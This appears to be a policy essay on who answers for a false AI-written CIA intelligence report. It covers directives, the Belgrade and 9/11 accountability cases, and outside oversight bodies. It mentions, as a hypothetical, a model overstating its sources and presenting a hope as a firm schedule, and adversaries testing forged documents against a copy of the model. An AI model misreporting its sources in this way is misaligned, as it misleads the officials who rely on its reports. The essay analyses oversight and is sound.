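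During a recall, an AI model that searches by meaning could help find sentences that repeat the employee's claim in different words and without a citation, which a search for "report 4471" would miss. It would also return some products that base the same conclusion on other evidence, so an analyst would have to read each product before anyone recalled it.

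## Who inside the agency answers for an error

After an agency recalls a false report, it still has to decide who answers for the error. Answering for an error can mean explaining it, correcting it or accepting a penalty, and a different person may have to do each. The agency can start by asking the analyst who wrote the report, but the rules don't specify whom to ask first when an AI system wrote it.

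### What the written rules say

ODNI's general rule, in ICD 505, is that intelligence personnel "remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that come from insights "gleaned using AI", so an agency can't simply blame the AI system. But "personnel" covers everyone who works at the agency, and the rule assumes that an officer used the AI system and learned something from it. If nobody read the invented port assessment before it went out, the first person to learn anything from it could be the official who received it, who probably doesn't work for the agency.

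ICD 505 also makes personnel accountable for using each AI system only as intended. An officer who used a translation tool to write the port assessment would answer for that misuse even if every sentence was correct. Personnel must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's recommendations. This lets them reject a draft but doesn't expressly require them to read it.

Each agency, through its chief AI officer, must set up a process "for identifying accountability" for inaccurate outputs. The CIA does not appear to have published its process, so outsiders can't tell whether it holds a person, an office or a committee accountable. ICD 505 uses the phrase "accountable official" only of the chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, who is accountable for implementing the directive, not for individual reports.

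Under ICD 203, agency heads must ensure that analytic products "properly apply" the standards, in ODNI's wording. They must also designate a person or office to respond to analysts' concerns about a product. If no analyst worked on the port assessment, there may be nobody who knows it well enough to raise a concern.

NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), makes "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" accountable for meeting certain obligations "at every level of command". Those obligations concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, so they would not cover an honest mistake about submarines. The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable but does not specify which official is responsible when it isn't. It defines "AI incident response", which includes recovering from technical malfunctions,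 but does not assign it to anyone.

None of these documents names the individual who answers for a false report that no analyst wrote. The director has a general duty under ICD 203, and everyone else shares one under ICD 505. An agency could name someone in its own rules, and the CIA may have done so in secret.

### What "key decisions" could mean

Ellis has said that people will make the "key decisions," but it is unclear which ones are key. Writing and using a report involves at least six decisions. The table shows who would make each one if a program drafted the port assessment without human intervention.

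| Decision | Example | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Ask about submarines and not about cargo traffic | The official who wants to know and the officer who writes the request |
| The sources | Use the dredging contract but not a local blog | The program, from the files that people let it search |
| The judgments | Conclude that the navy will probably base submarines there | The program |
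| The wording | Write that the contractor "hopes" to finish by June, or "will" | The program |
| The release | Send the report to its readers | An officer, unless release is automatic |
| The action | Send a surveillance ship to the port | The official who reads the report |

Read most broadly, Ellis's words mean that people make all six. The agency could then identify who was responsible for an error by finding the step that went wrong. But it could not keep that promise if it produced a report as autonomous as the one Politico described, because the program would have made the judgments and chosen the wording.

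On the narrowest reading, only the action is a key decision. The CIA could automate the other five steps and still keep its promise, because the president or another official would decide whether to send the ship. That official would answer for the decision, but no one at the agency would have made the judgment it was based on.

This would put the responsibility on the person least able to check the report. As Martin notes, the officials who rely on intelligence can't sit in on another government's deliberations or see its missiles. They therefore can't be expected to find the errors in a report on either.

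The assurance might also refer to the release, in which case responsibility depends on what the releasing officer approves. An officer who has read the evidence and agrees with the judgments is almost an author. But if the officer has confirmed only the classification and the distribution list, there is still nobody responsible for the judgments.

A trade-press article, *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*, describes the plan as leaving "final judgment" to human officers. Ellis doesn't go that far in his quoted remarks, and "final judgment" could mean either the conclusion or the sign-off. The assurance would be most useful if it covered both, because those are the agency's last chances to stop a false claim from reaching an official.

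### Theories of responsibility

Large organizations had trouble assigning blame long before AI. In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands." So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether the official's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known. He rejected automatically blaming whoever is in charge, since that person may have had little to do with the error. He also rejected blaming the organization as a whole, because that excuses the people in it.

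The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, there may be no one who can fairly be blamed for its errors, rather than too many candidates as in Thompson's problem. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could control it and predict what it would do. If the machine's behavior depends on what it has learned, perhaps neither could. Blaming them would then be unfair and blaming the machine would be pointless, which leaves a "responsibility gap".

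One objection is that there is no gap in responsibility, because whoever chose to deploy the system answers for what it does. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that the military chain of command could divide responsibility for an autonomous weapon between the commanders who use it and the people who develop it. The same argument applies to a CIA model. Nobody could predict which sentence of the port assessment the model would get wrong, but anyone who had read the test results knew it would get some wrong. People who knowingly take a risk generally answer for the result, even if they couldn't foresee its exact form.

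The objection is strong for citation errors, since an agency can measure how often they occur. It is weaker for a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Defenders of the responsibility gap can also point out that deploying a well-tested system may be sensible and still lead to a disaster, with nobody at fault.

Errors that are nobody's fault also happen without AI. A careful analyst can believe a skilled liar, and the agency may have no one to punish. Somebody still has to explain what happened, warn readers and prevent a repeat, and filling those duties matters much more to the agency than having someone to blame.

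In practice, an agency may blame the wrong person for an error. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, called this a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

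A releasing officer for AI-written reports could easily end up in this position. Suppose the officer has to approve 40 reports like the port assessment in an eight-hour day. That allows 12 minutes for each, enough to check two of its 40 statements at five minutes apiece. If one statement is false, the officer has a 5% chance of checking it. If the officer recognizes 70% of the errors in the statements they check, the chance of catching this one is only 3.5%, so the agency would know whom to blame for the error, but the reader would have almost no protection from it.

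An officer who signs 40 reports a day without reading them bears some blame, because they could refuse or complain. How much blame depends on what happens to officers who refuse.

Theories of "meaningful human control" concern what an operator needs before it is fair to hold them responsible. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system, understood what it could do, and recognized their own responsibility for its effects.

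SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) applies the idea to espionage. At every critical point, such as the final decision to recruit an agent, "an accountable human must be able to exercise final judgment". Its examples concern running agents, but the word "able" is also useful for writing reports. An officer who has no access to a restricted file on the port can't judge whether the assessment should have used it. These accounts don't specify how much time or understanding is enough, so an agency could claim meaningful control when it has very little.

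### The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and wounding 20. They had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 meters away, a target the CIA had proposed.

George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the error to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). An intelligence officer had the supply agency's street address but located the building using a land navigation method that gives only an approximate position. Officials reviewed the proposal at three CIA meetings, and nobody questioned the method. The CIA sent the military a file with no warning that the location was uncertain, so the military's reviewers assumed the location was correct.

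One CIA officer who learned of the proposal by chance thought the location was wrong. He phoned a military officer in Naples three days before the bombing and called again on the day, when the aircraft was already on its way. His doubts never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

Tenet told Congress that "ultimate responsibility" for the intelligence failure was his. He also said that no single person or organization had caused it and that he would assign individual responsibility. An internal accountability board then went through the actions of the people involved. In a memorandum released as CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the board asked the inspector general for more facts, including:

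- who normally assigned and reviewed the officer's work
- whether he had told anyone that he was unsure of the location
- why someone who heard on the day of the bombing that the building might be wrong did not tell his supervisor.

These questions are also worth asking about an AI-written report. The agency could answer them only if it had recorded who ran the program, who reviewed the draft and what warnings they saw.

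The CIA announced the penalties in April 2000. It dismissed one employee and gave six others, including a senior official and four managers, penalties ranging from an oral warning to a letter of reprimand, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. Tenet praised an officer who had raised concerns about the target. In the Voice of America report *CIA-Embassy*, Swan (2000) described the dismissed employee as mid-level and said the lesser penalties also blocked raises and promotions for a year.

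The number of CIA officers sanctioned is disputed. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000), US officials told China that they had sanctioned eight, including the one they fired. US news reports account for seven, and the CIA did not name any of the officers.

A lawyer for one reprimanded man told Voice of America that his client and the others punished were scapegoats for a faulty system. The Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* describes a lawsuit by a CIA operative who said his boss could have prevented the bombing by checking with people who knew Belgrade. His lawyers said the agency had "falsely blamed" mid-level and junior staff. Managers were also penalized, which weakens that complaint but doesn't refute it. Tenet, who had accepted ultimate responsibility, remained director until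 2004.

### The September 11 review and the Iraq estimate

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found no illegal conduct, but concluded that some officers had not shown the "reasonable level of professionalism, skill, and diligence" that agency rules required.

One of their findings illustrates the problem of many hands. Between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people, including analysts, operations officers and managers, read at least one of six CIA cables about the travel of two men who later became hijackers. No one got the men onto the State Department's watchlist until late August 2001. The investigators attributed this to excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and poor management. They recommended that a board review two former chiefs of the Counterterrorist Center for their oversight of the watchlisting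 program, but did not suggest that it examine every reader of the cables.

The report's general principle was that a systemic failure "should not absolve responsible officials from accountability". If many people fail in the same way, the managers who should have noticed and corrected the process have to answer for it. The report recommended a board of people from outside the agency. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Plans No Discipline Over 9/11* reported that at least a dozen officers would have faced review.

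Porter Goss, who had become CIA director in 2004, refused to set up the board. As a member of Congress, he had been among those who asked for the review. In *Statement on CIA Office of the Inspector General Report*, Goss (2005) said no one person or group could have prevented the attacks and about half of the named officers had retired. The agency was already addressing all 20 systemic problems in the report. He also thought singling out officers who had taken on difficult jobs would "send the wrong message to our junior officers about taking risks".

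John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, supported the decision the same day in *Statement by Ambassador John D. Negroponte* (2005). Michael Hayden, a later CIA director, agreed with it in 2007, according to The New York Sun's *Goss Rejected Plan To Evaluate Tenet's Performance*. The review therefore led to no disciplinary board and apparently to no penalties.

Goss's argument about risk has some merit. If officers expect punishment for every AI error, they may avoid useful tools or hide the mistakes they find. But the board would only have judged performance and could have cleared people. By refusing to convene it, Goss also gave up the chance to establish which managers should have fixed the watchlisting program.

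Few people seem to have faced consequences for the mistaken October 2002 estimate on Iraq. One of its errors was to claim that aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were probably for a nuclear program rather than rockets. A presidential commission called the work of the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center on the tubes a "gross failure". The center's two main rocket analysts said they didn't know the dimensions of an earlier Iraqi rocket that used similar tubes, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had published details of it in 1996.

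Both analysts received performance awards in each of the three years before the story broke, according to CBS News' *Intel Failures Analysts Rewarded*. The Pentagon said the awards recognized their overall work. In 2005, Mother Jones' opinion post *Why is the NIC still standing?* said that the people responsible for the estimate's worst sections were still in their jobs. The post is a weak source on personnel matters, but no agency appears to have announced any discipline over the estimate.

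The commission also proposed that Negroponte hold individual agencies accountable for past failures. PBS (2005) reported that in June 2005 the White House said the proposal needed further study.

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the agency imposed penalties when it could trace immediate deaths to one officer's method and to meetings where participants failed to question it. It imposed no comparable penalties when many people had overlooked something or when analysts had reached a bad judgment. A false AI-written report would often resemble the cases without such penalties, so the agency may well find nobody responsible unless it names someone in advance.

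### Tracing one false judgment

Suppose the port assessment says a submarine base is "very likely" within a year, and an official sends a surveillance ship to watch the port. The year passes and no submarines arrive. That alone doesn't prove the judgment was wrong, since even very likely events sometimes don't happen.

The agency checks anyway and finds two errors. The program could not open a restricted file showing that the navy had cancelled its order for mooring equipment. It also reported the contractor's hope of finishing by June as a firm schedule. Without those errors, the assessment's wording would have been "roughly even chance". Five people inside the agency might have to answer for the errors.

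| Person | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, who wrote the request and ran the program | The log listed a file that the program could not open | Ask someone with access to read it |
| Releasing officer, who approved the report | Nobody had compared the completion date with its source | Hold the report until someone did |
| System owner, who manages the program, its instructions and its file permissions | The program often meets restricted files and writes a full assessment anyway | Make it warn the operator or stop |
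| Chief AI officer, who oversees the agency's AI systems | In tests, the model regularly overstated its sources | Restrict it to drafts that an analyst would check |
| Director | Officers had 12 minutes to review each report | Hire more reviewers or release fewer reports |

Each person's share of responsibility depends on what happened. If the operator saw the warning about the file and ignored it, the operator bears most of the responsibility for the omission. If the log was on a screen that operators couldn't open, the responsibility belongs to the system owner. One missed file might be bad luck, but after 50 similar cases the owner should have treated the problem as a defect.

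The error about the contractor's schedule is different because someone could have caught it by reading the source. If an analyst told the releasing officer that all 40 statements had been checked, the officer has a reasonable excuse and the analyst has to explain the error. If nobody said so, the officer approved an unchecked report and should say why.

The chief AI officer would probably never have seen the port assessment, but is responsible for letting the agency use the model for this purpose despite its test results. The director couldn't have known about the missing file either, but could have known that the review process gave officers no time to review. The inspector general took the same approach to September 11, holding managers responsible for the process that failed rather than for each cable.

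So different people are responsible for the two errors, and a single name on the report would hide that. But if the report had no name, the official who sent the ship might have to contact five people before one agreed to explain.

### Ways to assign responsibility in advance

The simplest option is to name a releasing officer for every AI-written report. Readers would know whom to call, and the agency would know who had to start a recall. The officer needs enough time to review the report, access to its sources and the authority to refuse release. Otherwise the officer becomes the crumple zone that Elish described, blamed for errors they had little power to prevent.

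A second option is to require an analyst to adopt each draft and answer for its judgments as if they had written it. This fits ICD 203 best but takes the longest, because the analyst would have to check every statement and also think through the five judgments. An agency that bought the model to save analysts' time may not want this option.

Making the system owner answer for errors would give the people who can change the program a reason to fix it. They are also best placed to notice when the same fault appears in many reports. But they may know nothing about submarines or the port, and so be unable to tell whether a judgment is sensible.

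The director could instead answer for everything, as Tenet said he did after Belgrade. That helps when the agency has to explain a failure to Congress, but not when a reader needs to know by the next day why a footnote doesn't support the text.

Detailed records would support any of these options. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes an auditable log of analysts' work, including the alternatives they considered and the source biases they weighed, which finished reports usually leave out. For the port assessment, the log could show whether a person or the program rejected the cargo explanation. But duties have to be assigned separately from the records. The inspector general was able to establish that 50 to 60 people had read the cables on the two hijackers, but that didn't make any one of them responsible for acting.

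For reports that go to policymakers, dividing responsibility among three people would probably work best. An analyst would answer for the judgments, the releasing officer for confirming that the analyst had really checked them, and the system owner for faults that recur. The report could list all three, by staff number if their names are secret. For low-risk material, such as summaries of local newspapers, a releasing officer and a system owner might be enough.

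The agency should also protect people who report errors. ICD 505 already requires procedures for reporting the misuse of AI, anonymously where appropriate. The praise for the officer who doubted the Belgrade target set a useful precedent, but nobody passed his warning to a senior manager in time.

*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes a gradual, three-phase change that would make it harder to have a named releasing officer answer for errors. In the first phase, AI automates repetitive tasks and officers verify its output. In the second, it works with officers to develop hypotheses. In the third, it acts as a strategic partner, and people concentrate on oversight, ethics, leadership and "final decisionmaking". Grunspan is a retired CIA officer and the other two work on the agency's digital strategy, but the article does not represent official policy.

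In the last phase, teams of officers and AI systems would be "self-directed units" that could act "without needing to escalate decisions". Collection, analysis and dissemination would happen at the same time. This could get urgent warnings to officials sooner, and an officer on the team may understand the subject better than a distant manager. The article mentions human oversight several times but does not explain who would answer if a team passed on something false.

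If information flows to officials continuously, there may be no finished report for a releasing officer to approve. The agency could instead name one officer on each team who answers for everything the team sends out during a shift. That officer would need to know what the AI system had sent and be able to stop the flow, and both would get harder as the system got faster.

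## Checks from outside the agency

The CIA's managers may be slow to look for errors they would have to answer for. People outside management can look too, but many can't see the reports, and those who can usually can't order the agency to correct errors.

| Who | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's evaluators | The finished products they choose to grade | ODNI can direct agencies to apply ICD 203, but has no express power there to recall a report |
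| Analytic ombuds | What analysts bring, and what an inquiry turns up | Nothing directly, only recommendations |
| Intelligence committees of Congress | Secret documents and testimony | Evidence by subpoena, and changes through laws and budgets |
| CIA inspector general | Nearly all CIA records | Access to staff and files, but not a correction |
| Company that supplied the model | The model and its test results, but usually not the report | Only what its contract allows |
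| The public | What officials or leakers disclose | Very little |

### Evaluations by ODNI

ODNI's evaluators grade finished products from all the intelligence agencies against ICD 203. According to *Objectivity*, an archived ODNI web page, the evaluators graded hundreds of products, and ODNI also interviewed senior officials who read them. The findings go to Congress.

A single false report could easily escape this check. Suppose the agencies publish 50,000 products a year and ODNI grades 500. If it chose them at random, the invented port assessment would have a 1% chance of being graded. In practice ODNI picks particular regions or subjects each year, so the chance is higher if foreign navies are on the list and close to zero if they aren't.

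The port assessment could also get a good grade despite its errors, because it cites its sources, uses the right likelihood terms and offers an alternative. An evaluator would have to open the contractor's document to learn that "hopes to finish by June" had become a firm date. ODNI could review AI-written reports separately, but it would need a list of them and evaluators with time to read the sources.

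ODNI had about 2,000 employees in January 2025 and little more than half that number by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). ODNI (2025) announced the first large cut, of over 40%, under Tulsi Gabbard. She left in June 2026, and Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no national security experience, became acting director. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* (2026) reported that he had completed a fourth round of layoffs by 26 July. Jay Clayton has since taken over. The exact size of the workforce is secret, so outsiders can't tell how many evaluators remain.

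President Trump, many Republicans in Congress and some former intelligence officials say the office had grown far beyond what lawmakers intended. Even critics of the cuts don't claim it had transformed analysis. Curlee and Feinberg wrote in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026) that the office's improvements to analytic standards were "largely at the margins" and that many of its directives simply tell agencies to write their own policies. But a weak outside check is still worth having when a program can write reports faster than the CIA can review them.

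ODNI also needs the CIA's cooperation, and relations between the two were still tense in October, according to Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026). Clayton has a conflict of interest because he also runs White House AI policy, and a poor grade for AI-written reports could reflect badly on a program he is supposed to promote.

### The analytic ombuds

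The rules still provide for an analytic ombuds. The 2004 intelligence reform act requires the director of national intelligence to identify someone to hear analysts' concerns, and ICD 203 gives the job to a senior executive with no other position in ODNI. Curlee described the post in the present tense in late July 2026. The public record does not make clear who holds it now, or whether anyone does.

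The ombuds reports to ODNI's deputy director for mission integration. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the deputy director, Will Ruger, went on administrative leave in June, while Curlee and Feinberg wrote that Pulte had fired the head of the office. Trent Maul, who leads ODNI's analytic work, had gained responsibilities by October, but it is unclear whether he supervises the ombuds.

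A CIA analyst with a complaint normally has to use the CIA's own channels first, but can go straight to the ODNI ombuds if those channels would not keep the complaint confidential. The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity surveys its staff every year. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes *The Atlantic* as reporting that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. The survey results are not public, and it is unclear how many people responded.

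Many analysts may not know where to complain. In 2021–2022 survey results that ODNI released, 63% of respondents across the intelligence agencies knew what their own agency's ombuds did. Of those, 88% knew how to contact the ombuds, which is about 55% of all respondents.

With an AI-written report, there may be no analyst to complain. If a manager changes "roughly even chance" to "very likely" in a human analyst's draft, the analyst will probably notice and may object. If the manager instead changes the program's instructions to get the same result, an engineer might notice, but ODNI offers the ombuds' help to "analysts", and an engineer may not count as one.

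Someone else could still come forward, such as a reviewer or an analyst in another office who knows the port. The ombuds may also be able to start an inquiry without a complaint, although the directive describes inquiries as part of being available to analysts. The agency could strengthen this check by opening it to anyone who operates or reviews an AI system. It could also assign each AI-written report to an analyst who knows the subject and has the right to object.

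The ombuds could only recommend a correction, and the recommendation would go to the same leaders who may have caused the problem. Curlee calls the arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". She proposes giving the ombuds the protections of an inspector general and a direct line to the congressional committees.

### The intelligence committees

Federal law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees fully and currently informed, including about significant intelligence failures. The committees can question officials in secret, subpoena documents and write conditions into law. However, they can't read everything the CIA produces, and the CIA can't tell them about errors it hasn't noticed.

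It is unclear whether any member of Congress has asked about the CIA's AI-generated report. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, in which Senator Mark Kelly's office announces new rules for intelligence agencies' use of AI, doesn't mention the report. Members may have raised it in a closed session.

The congressional intelligence committees may look harder from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Jim Himes, who will chair the House committee, plans to investigate retaliatory firings and whether analysts have censored themselves, according to *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Those investigations aren't about AI, but an inquiry into pressure on analysts could reasonably cover who writes the models' instructions.

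### What the law on AI requires

Congress has told ODNI to set rules for testing AI. The statute, 50 U.S.C. 3334m, reproduced on congress.wiki, requires minimum guidelines for monitoring models, auditing them and deciding when to retrain or retire them. ODNI must review its policies every year. The policies must apply as far as possible to publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems, which could include the model behind the CIA's report.

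The statute also requires testing standards proportionate to risk, including benchmarks for performance, safety and trustworthiness across common uses. Its examples of those uses are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, but not writing intelligence assessments. The list is open-ended, so ODNI could add a benchmark for unsupported statements or overconfident judgments, but the statute doesn't expressly require one.

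It is also unclear who is doing this work. The statute assigns the standards to the intelligence community's chief AI officer or someone else the director designates. It mentions the officer's post but doesn't create it, and *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (Federal News Network, July 2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone held the post. ICD 505 gives that officer several other duties, including receiving agencies' waivers, so a vacancy would weaken those functions as well as the testing.

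The intelligence authorization act for 2026 is part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It amended the AI rules to designate chief AI officers and require agencies to track how their AI systems perform, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025). An agency could use those records to tell whether a model's drafts were getting worse, but only if it measured errors in the text as well as speed and cost.

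### The bills for 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its authorization bill for 2027 by 14 votes to 3, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would put most of ICD 203's standards into law, so a director could no longer weaken them by rewriting the directive. This is the bill's most important change for AI-written reports, although it is outside the part on AI. The wording of most of the tradecraft standards would change from "should" to "shall".

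The bill's standards would apply to any product that an agency publishes using several types of intelligence to give an assessment or update. This definition doesn't depend on who wrote the product, so it would cover the port assessment. But the objectivity standard requires "an analyst" to be aware of their own assumptions, and the bill has no provision for reports written without an analyst. Agencies would also have to measure how well they follow the standards and use the results to evaluate "individual performance", so they would have to decide whose performance to evaluate when a report has no human author.

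Each product of 300 words or more would need a section explaining its sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes from earlier analysis. A reader of the port assessment could use that section to see what the program had failed to find. Products for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt, so the president, who has the most power to act on a mistake, would not get this explanation.

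Two of the bill's eleven sections on AI are about targeting. One would have the director of national intelligence review AI used in intelligence that informs lethal strikes, and tell Congress how autonomous each tool is and whether a person must review its output before release. The accounts of the CIA's report leave out both facts, but the review would probably not cover an assessment of where a navy will base submarines.

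The bill would have the National Intelligence Council study how leading AI models could cause errors in targeting, find where each error arises and propose ways to catch it. The committee approved this in May. By late June, about 20 of the council's staff had left or lost their jobs, including senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe. The council may no longer have enough people to do the study.

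One of Senator Mark Kelly's amendments would require a report to Congress on newly considered uses of AI, covering the risks, planned testing and safeguards. If this had been law earlier, it might have required the CIA to tell Congress about its plan to generate an intelligence report with AI. Another amendment would require labels on AI outputs. Kelly's office describes this rule as covering "all outputs from an AI system", but the title of the bill's labelling section refers only to targeting.

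The U.S. Senate bill would also require Senate confirmation for the CIA's deputy director, the post Ellis holds. Senators could then publicly ask future nominees what "key decisions" means.

The House committee approved a separate bill in July. It would create the chief AI officer's post in law and "significantly" increase funding for advanced models, though the public version gives no figures. The two chambers have to agree on one text and may drop provisions in the process. Federal News Network noted that the House bill's reforms of open-source intelligence did not make it into the previous year's act.

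### Inspectors general

The CIA's inspector general can investigate a single error more deeply than anyone else outside the chain of command. The office is part of the agency, but the Senate confirms its head, who reports to Congress as well as the director. Investigators can question employees and read the program's logs, the draft and the sources. The director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days.

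It is unclear whether the inspector general has audited the CIA's use of AI. The office's reports are usually secret, and some become public only long afterwards. The office finished its September 11 review in 2005, and the CIA released the summary in 2007, after Congress required it to. The review also showed that the office could recommend an accountability board but couldn't make the director convene one.

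A legal duty to audit doesn't guarantee a useful audit. Intelligence agencies have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, and only one has received a clean result, according to the House bill. Auditing a model's judgments is less familiar than auditing accounts, so the first attempts may also go badly.

A second inspector general covers the whole intelligence community. The House bill would give that office the same law enforcement powers that inspectors general have at cabinet departments. Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, supports the change and argues that such powers could have exposed past abuses sooner. The powers would help if someone had falsified a log, but would make little difference to an honest error about a dredging contract.

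CIA employees can take an urgent concern to the congressional committees, but must first get directions from the director on how to do so securely. The U.S. Senate bill would let them go ahead if the director had not replied within seven days. A disagreement over one judgment might not qualify as urgent, but evidence that managers knew a program kept sending false reports would be much more likely to qualify.

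### The companies that supply models

When a model runs on an agency's classified network, the company that made it usually can't see the questions, documents or answers. The company does know how it trained the model, how the model did in tests and what other customers have complained about. If the port assessment overstated its sources, the company might recognize the fault, but only if someone described it.

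The agency could report a model's mistake to the company that made the model without exposing the intelligence source. It could write an invented example with the same structure, such as a contractor who hopes to open a bridge by June, and check that the model makes the same mistake. The company could then look for the cause and warn other customers.

The CIA's contracts with AI companies are largely secret, so their terms on errors are unknown. The statute on AI gives some idea of what they should contain, since it requires ODNI's policies to set minimum documentation for models bought from outside and to specify how agencies will enforce performance objectives through contracts. A contract could require the company to disclose known faults and its own test results. A guarantee that every report is true would be worthless, because no model can avoid all errors.

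The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that NSPM-11 requires suppliers to get the government's approval before changing or disabling a system. The rule is meant to prevent a company from switching off a system during an operation, but it could also delay a repair. If a company found that its model misread ship manifests and the agency refused an update, the agency would be responsible for later errors of that kind.

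Ellis's refusal to let companies dictate lawful uses similarly leaves the CIA responsible for how it uses their models. If a company can't forbid the agency to use its model for key judgments, it can't fairly be blamed for that choice. The agency also decides whether the model is good enough, which documents it can search and how much review its drafts get. The company would still be at fault if it hid bad test results or delivered a different model from the one it promised.

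Buying from several suppliers, as Ellis wants, could make faults harder to trace. If one company's model finds the documents, another's model writes the text and a contractor connects the two, each can plausibly blame the others. Only the agency could see the whole system, so it would have to trace the fault itself.

### What secrecy prevents

Researchers outside the government can test the public version of a model the CIA uses, but not the CIA's version with its instructions, files and search tools, so the error rates they find are at best a rough guide to the CIA's. They also can't check the CIA's reports, so they can't tell whether a particular report was good.

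Someone harmed by a false report would find it hard to sue. The owner of a ship that US forces boarded by mistake might never learn that an AI system had misidentified the cargo. If the owner found out and sued, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

The Supreme Court recognized the state secrets privilege in 1953, in *United States v. Reynolds*. The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash wanted the accident report, and the Air Force said releasing it would reveal secret equipment. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but the courts refused. A secrecy claim can therefore protect an agency from embarrassment even if the officials who make it are sincere.

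Corrections stay secret too, because recall notices go only to cleared readers. If an official has repeated a recalled claim in public, the agency may be unable to correct it without revealing its source.

There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. Publishing the port assessment, or even a detailed account of its errors, could identify the employee who saw the dredging order, and he could go to prison or die. Details of the system would also help an adversary. A navy that knew which model the CIA used could test false documents on its own copy until it found some that the model accepted as genuine.

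These reasons for secrecy are weaker for totals. A statement that the CIA sent out 2,000 AI-written reports last year and recalled four would not identify a source. ODNI has published yearly statistics on electronic surveillance since 2014, and the analyst survey figures came from a document marked top secret that was released with other passages blacked out. The Senate bill's review of AI in targeting would similarly produce an unclassified report with an optional secret annex.

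Some totals could mislead. For example, four recalls out of 2,000 reports might mean that the reports were accurate or that hardly anyone checked them. An error rate from a random sample would be more useful. If evaluators compared 300 reports with their sources and found serious errors in six, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. ODNI could publish that figure with the definition of a serious error and the share of reports that a person fully reviewed before release.

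The agencies could also run the same system on public documents, with a question such as whether a commercial port will expand within a year, and publish the draft with its sources. Outsiders could then measure how often the system overstates a source, without putting anyone at risk, though the result would not show how the system handles secret reporting.
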